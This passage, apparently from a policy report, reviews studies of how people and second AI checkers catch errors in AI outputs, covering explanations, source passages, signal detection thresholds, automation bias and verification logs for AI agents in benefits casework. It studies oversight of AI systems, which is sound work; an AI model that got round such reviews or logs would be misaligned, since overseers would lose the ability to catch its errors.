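The model depends mainly on how much effort checking takes and how serious an error is, and people respond to both. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The main measure was how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion and so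 let an error through.

Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones, because tracing the route took more effort. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference on easy and medium mazes, but on the hardest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue wherever it passed through a wall, so checking took almost no effort, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

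In the fourth experiment, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. All 114 participants worked for both bonuses. In the last experiment, people gave up more of their pay to have the highlighted route than the written one.

These results fit the idea that people weigh up whether to check, and count against the view that accepting AI errors is a fixed human weakness. They are less informative about how much checking to expect in a benefits office. A maze has one right answer that anyone can confirm by tracing the route, and participants knew from practice rounds that the AI made mistakes. Most importantly, participants kept the bonus themselves, whereas a caseworker who catches an error usually saves somebody else's money or time. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test whether people check as carefully when a stranger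 benefits.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, using a sample that matched the population on age, income and other characteristics. They asked, in an open-ended question, whether people check results from generative AI, and if so why and how. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

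Many of the reasons people gave match parts of the model. They said they check when a task matters, when it is for work, or when a mistake would embarrass them. One wrote, "Always as I am responsible for the results." Others skip checking because the task is unimportant, because they trust the tool, or because checking defeats the purpose of using it. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one respondent explained. Some checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the results. That is sensible if their trust is justified, but an error they missed would have increased it just as much as a correct answer.

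People also mean different things by checking. Only 25% of the 890 mentioned comparing the output with another source, though others may have done so without saying it. Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this could lead people to skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. A reviewer who checks only when suspicious spends no time on plausible errors, so their detection rate for those errors is close to zero, even if they feel diligent.

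The survey relies on self-reports, and people may claim to check more than they do. It also covers the general public, more of whom used AI for personal tasks than for work. Officials may well check more often, because they have duties and managers that most respondents did not, but their caseloads may also leave them less time to check.

### Why time saved is not enough

The title *Counting the Bandages* refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds but spent two minutes bandaging his throat. An office makes the same mistake if it measures only how quickly staff finish, because the quickest way to finish is to skip the check. For example, suppose two analysts use AI to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One finds and corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other approves the draft after 6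 minutes, which saves 28 minutes more but leaves both errors in the brief.

To compare the two fairly, an office needs to count the errors in the finished work, with and without the tool, using assessors who don't know which is which. It can then calculate the break-even cost of an error:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ additional escaped errors per task.

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks saves 600 minutes for each extra error. It is worth using if an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes of staff time, and otherwise the office would do better without it. The office doesn't have to know exactly how much harm an error does, only whether it is more or less than that.

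Counting the time needed to fix errors changes how some well-known results look. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took about 38 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo each extra wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. But on ordinary consulting tasks in the same research, AI made the work both faster and better, so counting errors can also strengthen the case for a tool.

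Estimates of the time AI saves should also include review. In 2025 OpenAI announced that leading models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure covers only the model's working time. When an expert reviewed each output from GPT-5 and redid the ones that failed, OpenAI's researchers estimated that the whole process was between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast as the expert alone. Review took 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the task by hand, so even with an instant model that made no mistakes, the process would have been less than four times as fast as the expert alone. The researchers' estimate assumes that the experts' review missed nothing.

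Staff are poor judges of the time they save. Software developers in a 2025 study by the research organisation METR misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points, believing it had helped when it had slowed them down. Timing the work avoids that problem but doesn't count the errors. The Home Office says its asylum summaries save 23 minutes per transcript. That could be a real gain, or part of it could be time saved by not checking for errors.

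## Which aids help a reviewer find errors

Making errors quicker to find also saves an office time and, in the checking-time model, reduces the number that go undetected. Software can show the reviewer a passage from the source, an explanation, a question to answer before accepting the output, or a second AI system's opinion. Some of these aids make errors easier to find, but others mainly make people more willing to accept what they see.

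### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper compares two explanations that both consist of highlighted text. In one, an AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace. Anyone who reads the sentence can see that the answer is right. In the other, a system classes a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlights will accept the wrong answer, and one who wants to be sure has to read the whole review, as they would without the highlights.

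One of the most common explanations for a score is a list of the factors that raised or lowered it. If software predicts that somebody will reoffend, such a list may help an official understand the prediction, but it can't show whether the prediction is correct. Such lists are more useful to developers and auditors who want to know how the model behaves across many cases. Occasionally a list exposes a serious flaw in a single case. Fok and Weld mention a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis could be right, so the doctor still has to read the scan from scratch.

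Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five of them, including the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The combination had this advantage in three of the other 24, but in those cases, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

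Their argument also helps explain why citations don't solve the problem of omissions. Suppose an AI system names one of three exits from a maze as the nearest and draws the route to it. The route proves that the exit can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the routes to all three to check this. For a 60-page referral, a list of the pages the summary doesn't cite would at least show the reviewer where to look for omissions.

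### Source passages compared with AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three aids at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They recruited 162 people online to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were plausible but false ones that the researchers had told the model to make up. The participants were in three groups of 54. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

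| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the rows above, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The share of correct judgements minus the share of accepted answers equals *q*(2*s* − 1), where *q* is the share of answers that were wrong and *s* is the detection rate. For the explanation group, the difference is 80.8 − 86.5, or −5.7 percentage points, so the detection rate is about 40%.

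The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. The explanation group accepted nearly every answer. In 1,000 answers, they would have missed about 180 wrong ones, compared with about 80 for people with the full article and 60 for people with the passages. Irons and colleagues confirmed that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups, though its members were just as confident in their judgements.

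An office that measured only overall accuracy could easily choose the wrong aid. If its tool were wrong 5% of the time and the estimated rates stayed the same, reviewers with explanations would judge 95% of outputs correctly, compared with 90% for reviewers with the full source. But the reviewers with explanations would miss more than twice as many errors.

Irons and colleagues think the passages worked better because they saved people the search but left the decision to them, whereas the explanations also recommended a decision. Their test put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. Participants also read that "a different AI" would check the answers, but the same model had written both the answers and the explanations. Explanations that gave the case for and against an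 answer might do less harm.

The passages also had limits. On simple answers, such as a location, the choice of aid made no clear difference to accuracy. On answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to an animal, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A case summary also combines several points, so three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to judge it. The study did not test omissions, and software that searches for passages resembling the answer cannot search for a fact the answer leaves out.

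Public staff might do better than these participants, who had no particular interest in the articles or expertise in checking them. But staff also work with longer and messier files. An office could give staff passages that link to the full file. Irons and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make outputs harder to accept, for example by asking people to decide before they see the AI's suggestion or by making them wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The designs were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the designs also made people follow correct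 suggestions less often. An office that used them might therefore catch more errors but reject more good outputs.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge cases more accurately before or after seeing an AI system's rating. The task was modelled on RisCanvi, a public system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's rating before they confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, and its rating in the last case contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who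 judged it afterwards.

Most of that advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34% at the same step in the group that had seen the rating from the start, and the difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's verdict outright. Most of those who had judged first and ended up wrong chose "medium". In the other two cases the AI was right, and seeing its rating first helped. Of the people who had seen it, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not.

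An office that asks reviewers for a first judgement should therefore record it and have a colleague check the cases where it differs from the AI system's output. Otherwise a correct first judgement can be lost without anyone noticing. This is practical for a score or a recommendation, but for a summary the reviewer would have to read the whole file first.

Designs that force people to think do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three such designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations. This may be because extra thought helps little when people have nothing to check a prediction against.

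Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about an AI system's plan help reviewers find errors. They asked 214 people to review five pieces of AI-written text, each with the plan behind it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the text. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step before giving their final verdict. A second group had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

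People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered a failed step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the study doesn't establish that either exercise works better than an ordinary review. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected good work.

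An adjusted analysis in the appendix gives an accuracy of 33% for people who looked for assumptions and 52% for people who did no exercise, which is the opposite of the main finding. Ghosh and colleagues describe the lower figure as a sign of fewer mistakes, so the analysis may have counted mistakes instead of correct answers. Until they clear this up, an office should not choose a prompt based on the study. It should not rely on staff preferences either, because participants found doing both exercises the most helpful, but this did not significantly reduce the errors they accepted.

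### A second AI system as checker

A second AI system can check every output, which staff rarely have time to do. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of checking on 30 items, which included computer code, tutorials and scripts for talks, each with five seeded errors. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that apparently wrote the items, reviewed them in a new session and found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (57%). Two separate reviews by Claude found a combined 64 errors (43%).

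If the two models' misses had been unrelated, together they would have found about 96 errors. They found fewer because they tended to miss the same ones. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who analysed more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Buying the checker from a different company therefore doesn't make its errors independent, and the problem may not go away as models improve.

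It is also unclear how much the mixed pair gained from using two different models. It did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of its advantage over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program matched findings to the seeded errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English.

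Both models were much worse at noticing what was missing. On average, a GPT-5.4 review found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions, and a Claude review found 48% and 19%. About seven in ten of the problems each model reported matched no seeded error, though some may have been real faults. Some false alarms came from gaps in the checker's knowledge, such as a report that a real feature of another company's product did not exist. A checker in a benefits office might similarly object to a rule that changed after the checker was trained.

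Older models did even worse. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two openly available models review research papers containing 145 deliberately inserted errors. The models found 12% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to cross-check the claims. When given only the text of a paper, they described figures they had not received in half of their reviews.

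Stronger models can do far better when they have something to check against. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, corrected every wrong figure it looked up in the company accounts. In Song's main comparison, the models saw only the document, with no source and no statement of what the author had asked for. Like a human reviewer, an AI checker needs a reference standard and access to the evidence. The automated checks on DBS summaries lack that access because they cover only the retrieved passages.

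A checker's benefit depends on how staff use it as well as on what it finds. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a checker flags 57% of the errors. A reviewer who looks only at flagged outputs will miss at least 22 errors. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors without a checker will miss 15. If that reviewer used the checker but still examined every output as carefully as before, they would miss 6 or 7, assuming their misses were unrelated to the checker's. But the CSIRO results suggest that people become less careful when they see an AI's approval.

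It would be safer to show staff only the problems the checker finds, each with a page reference. A reviewer can verify a claim like "Page 41 mentions an earlier allegation" in a minute, and could dismiss a false alarm as quickly.

### Checking work that took many steps

An agent's work is harder to check than a summary because the error may be anywhere in a long chain of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that a failure may be visible in only one screenshot deep in the record, and that an agent may succeed by an unexpected route. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gives the example of an agent that took 115 steps in two graphics programs and produced a pentagon when the user had asked for a triangle. If each step had a 1% chance of an uncorrected mistake, only 31% of 115-step tasks would end without one. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each step would need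 19 minutes to read the whole record.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people missed small errors with serious effects even when they had a detailed list of an agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

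In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a hidden way. They often missed the hidden faults yet felt highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Looking for errors is therefore not enough if the test would give the same result with or without the error.

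An AI agent updating a housing payment after a rent increase might find the claimant's record, read the new tenancy agreement, enter the rent, recalculate the payment and draft a letter. If it opens the record of another claimant with the same name, a reviewer who sees only the letter has little chance of noticing, because the new rent is correct, the calculation follows the rules and the letter reads well.

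To find the mistake, the reviewer needs a log that gives the reference number of every record the agent opened and the value before and after each change. The software that carries out the agent's actions should write this log, rather than the agent itself, because an agent that mistook one claimant for another would probably repeat the mistake in its own report. The reviewer also needs the sources as they stood when the agent acted, including the tenancy agreement and the original record, because somebody may have changed the live record since.

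Tests that anyone can rerun save the reviewer from reading every step. One test could compare the date of birth on the claimant's request with the date on the record the agent changed. Another could recalculate the payment with separate software, and a third could confirm that no other record had changed. Staff should write the tests from the original request before the agent starts, because a test based on the agent's plan could repeat any misunderstanding in it. They should run the tests on saved copies so that testing doesn't alter a claim or send a second letter.

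Such tests take work to write, and they can reject good results. *AgentHorizon* points out that existing tests of agents need a separate script for each task, and that an agent can produce a valid spreadsheet with its records in a different order than expected. Tests are therefore most practical for tasks an office repeats many times. They also find only the kinds of error somebody thought to test for. Comparing dates of birth would reveal that the agent had changed the wrong claimant's payment, but not that a letter to the right claimant did not mention the right to appeal.

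## Whether reviewers notice errors

A reviewer with the right sources on screen still has to decide whether something that looks odd is an error. Two addresses in a case summary may mean that the software mixed up two people, or that the claimant moved. Reviewers differ in how well they tell such cases apart and in how suspicious they have to be before they object.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

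Signal detection theory separately measures how well reviewers distinguish errors from correct outputs and how readily they report an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to human oversight of AI in a 2024 paper that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites.

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs cause more suspicion on average, but some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Objecting to a wrong output is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and objecting to a right output is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and for right ones, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both,

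*d*′ = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

A reviewer who finds 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs has a *d*′ of about 2.2. With a lower threshold for objecting, the same reviewer would find 88% of errors but reject 16% of correct outputs. With a higher threshold, they would find 44% of errors and reject 1% of correct outputs. Someone who objects at random has a *d*′ of zero, however often they object.

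In the CSIRO experiment on checking aids, people who saw AI explanations caught about half as many wrong answers as people who saw source passages, but they also rejected far fewer right ones. The two groups' sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was therefore almost equal, at an estimated 1.8 and 1.9. If these estimates are right, the explanations mostly made people more reluctant to object, and made errors only slightly harder to recognise.

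### Why reviewers of a good system stop objecting

Suppose the reviewer who finds 70% of errors and rejects 5% of right outputs checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. They catch 14 errors and reject 49 right outputs, so 14 of their 63 objections are justified. The office then buys a better tool that gets 2 outputs in 1,000 wrong. If the reviewer judges exactly as before, they will catch 1.4 errors on average and reject about 50 right outputs. They will object about 51 times, and about one objection in 37 will be justified.

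When a reviewer objects to an output, somebody has to reopen the file, a claimant may wait longer for a payment, and the reviewer may have to argue with a colleague. A reviewer whose objections are wrong 36 times out of 37 will probably start to let doubtful outputs pass.

Up to a point, they should. If a miss does *M* units of harm and a false alarm does *F*, the reviewer should object when

*L* > [(1 − *q*)/*q*] × (*F*/*M*),

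where *L* is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. When the error rate *q* falls from 2% to 0.2%, the first term on the right rises from 49 to 499, so the evidence has to be about ten times as strong. The reviewer's original threshold was the best one for a 2% error rate if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The last column of the table shows what happens if they adjust to the better tool.

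| Per 1,000 outputs | 20 errors | 2 errors, same threshold | 2 errors, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 14 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Right outputs rejected | 49 | 50 | 3 |
| Total objections | 63 | 51 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% | 29% |

The public is still better off with the more accurate tool, because fewer errors get past the reviewer. But the reviewer now finds fewer than a third of the tool's errors, even though their eyesight, training and effort haven't changed. An office that measured a detection rate of 70% with its old tool can't assume the same rate for a new one.

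In the checking-time model, reviewers spend less time checking a better tool. Here, they check just as carefully but need stronger evidence before they object. Both effects could occur in the same office.

Real reviewers may also raise their thresholds for objecting further than they should. They usually find out about a false alarm, because somebody reopens the case and finds nothing wrong, but they may never hear about an error they missed, especially if the claimant doesn't appeal. A reviewer who learns only from this feedback will conclude that they object too much.

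### Evidence on rare errors

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) describe earlier findings of the effect for weapons in baggage and abnormalities in medical scans, and report that people often miss rare hazards on the road too. Training does not eliminate the effect. A 2013 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), found it among newly trained airport screeners.

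*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew beforehand what share of each batch was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the share rose, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

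Majority votes of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than individuals did. A vote helps when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of three people has a 49% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two spot it is 48.5%. Having three officers judge every case could therefore miss more rare errors than having one do so, even if they are right about most cases.

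Epping and colleagues tried to change the threshold in a second study, on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had judged those correctly. When 50% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, rather than 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images that needed labels. This supports the idea that people set their thresholds by the errors they experience, and is one reason for an office to use seeded errors.

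None of these studies asked people to check AI outputs, so they can't show how many rare errors a caseworker will miss in a summary. The effect may be weak when the reviewer compares a date with its source, because a mismatch is overwhelming evidence of an error. It is likely to be stronger when the reviewer must judge whether a missing fact matters or whether a paragraph misrepresents what someone meant.

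### Failing to notice and following wrong advice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people watching for rare failures, which they do badly. Experiments in aviation and healthcare later documented automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In a 2010 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both this bias and complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a trusted system, as problems of attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on both papers to argue that a human "in the loop" may not notice what an AI system leaves out.

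Automation bias covers two failures that need different remedies. One caseworker doesn't notice that a summary has the wrong date because they never open the referral. Another sees the right date in the referral but uses the one in the summary, assuming the software must have had a reason. More time or a link to the source could help the first caseworker, but the second already has the evidence. The office's records would look the same in both cases, because they would show only that somebody approved a wrong date.

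It can also be hard to tell whether automation bias occurred. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that people may disagree about the right answer, such as what counts as a fair hiring decision. A reviewer who accepts the system's recommendation may then be deferring to it or may simply agree with it.

### Dutch experiments on public decisions

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people follow an algorithm when other evidence contradicts it. Participants in the Netherlands acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The instructions described the score as 95% accurate, and told some participants that it came from an algorithm and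 others that it came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, whether the algorithm or the consultants had produced the score.

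These results are good evidence that people don't automatically obey a number just because a computer produced it, but weaker evidence that reviewers catch errors. Participants saw the contrary evidence in the same table as the score, so they did not have to look for it. It is also unclear whether ignoring the score was the right decision, since someone who believed its advertised 95% accuracy might reasonably have followed it.

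Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when it belonged to El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname. The pattern was the same when the scores came from consultants, so there was no sign that the algorithm made the bias worse.

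The evidence for this bias is thin. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction of the difference. It lost significance when they excluded people who had not read the task properly, although this also shrank the sample. Among the civil servants the pattern was reversed, with 5.0% following the low score for El Amrani and 8.3% following it for a teacher with a Dutch surname.

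The civil servants answered the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked about algorithms in government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, at least for a time. The civil servants may instead have given the answers they thought they should, because the survey came from a panel linked to the government.

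In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials checked by hand the applications that an automated system had flagged. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

For a larger test, the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The instructions warned the third group that relying on the system could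 lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but followed neither very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. EU Policy Lab, the Commission's policy design team, wrote in a 2024 summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

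The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair system that preference disappeared, and with the generic one they discriminated against women. Small effects add up when every recommendation is biased in the same direction. If biased advice changed only one choice in 20, each reviewer could truthfully say that they usually ignored it, but women would lose 50 jobs in every 1,000 choices between a man and a woman.

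The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either system as with none, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that AI advice strengthens existing prejudices. It is also a limited test of whether reviewers will reject unfair advice, because it paid participants according to how well their chosen applicants performed. Most of them would have earned more by following either system than by making their own choices, so someone trying to maximise their pay had no reason to reject the generic one.

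*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 528 people screened job applicants for 16 occupations using simulated AI systems that preferred some racial groups. Participants' decisions mirrored the systems' bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious prejudice.

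### When the error is in plain sight

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a marking error that was very easy to notice. The teachers saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list stating which of its five answers were right. Four were right in one version, so the exercise deserved 8, and only one was right in the other, so it deserved 2. The teachers read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, and then gave their own.

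When the mark was too low, teachers ended up an average of 1.6 points from the right mark if they thought it came from AI, compared with 1.4 points if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference.

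If that pattern holds in public services, reviewers may be least likely to correct AI errors that hurt the claimant, such as a score too low to qualify for support. But the AI label explains only a small part of the problem. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been 3 points out, so even with a colleague's mark, teachers removed only about half the error on average. Many stayed close to the mark they had been given, whoever it came from.

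Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted a harsh AI because it seemed competent. This explanation is uncertain because teachers generally rated the AI as less able than the human marker, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own mark.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, in which radiologists made the opposite mistake by giving AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did.

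### Experiments with language models

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found few direct studies of AI advisers that organisations provide to their own staff or customers. Such studies would be the closest match to a caseworker's policy search tool. Most research on related tasks measures only whether people relied on a wrong answer. It seldom records whether they doubted the answer, tried to check it, or succeeded in checking it. An office needs to know which of these steps failed before it can choose a remedy.

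In one medical trial from the review, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and let some of them use one of three language models from 2024. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People working with them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The trial tested use of the models as a whole, including how people described the symptoms, so it doesn't isolate failures to notice errors. But it shows that a vendor's accuracy figure for a model is a poor guide to how accurate people are when they use it.

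Bo and colleagues tested three ways to reduce people's reliance on a model's wrong answers. The 400 participants worked on logic problems and numerical estimates. One method was a permanent disclaimer, another highlighted words the model was unsure of, and the third gave advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each made people accept fewer wrong answers in at least some conditions, but generally they did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. They seem to have made people more willing to reject advice of either kind. Some participants also became more confident after a poor decision.

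The evidence on warnings conflicts. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial in which telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings helped. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells, with help from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than people who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped.

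These results may differ because the tasks differ. Anyone who looks carefully can see which colour is more common, so a warning that makes people look is enough. A student who is unsure of the diagnosis may believe the warning and still not know which answer to reject. Even in the easy task, people who had AI help and a warning made more errors than people who worked alone. In an earlier study, Vicente and Matute found that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. If the same happens to caseworkers, the judgements they later make without the system may repeat its errors.

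*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to errors they have already seen. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each successful diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the success rates participants had seen, that chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so the bids fell much less than the tool's value. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have expected to do worse than the demonstration.

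Whether the tool failed on easy diagrams or hard ones made little difference to people's bids. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, so it can't show whether people notice more errors on easy tasks than on hard ones.

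### From a short task to daily casework

Some of these findings conflict because the studies compared different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm with a human adviser and found no extra deference to the algorithm. Vicente and Matute compared people who had AI help with people who had none and found that wrong advice did harm. Both findings can be true if people are also misled by wrong advice from colleagues, as the Greek teachers were.

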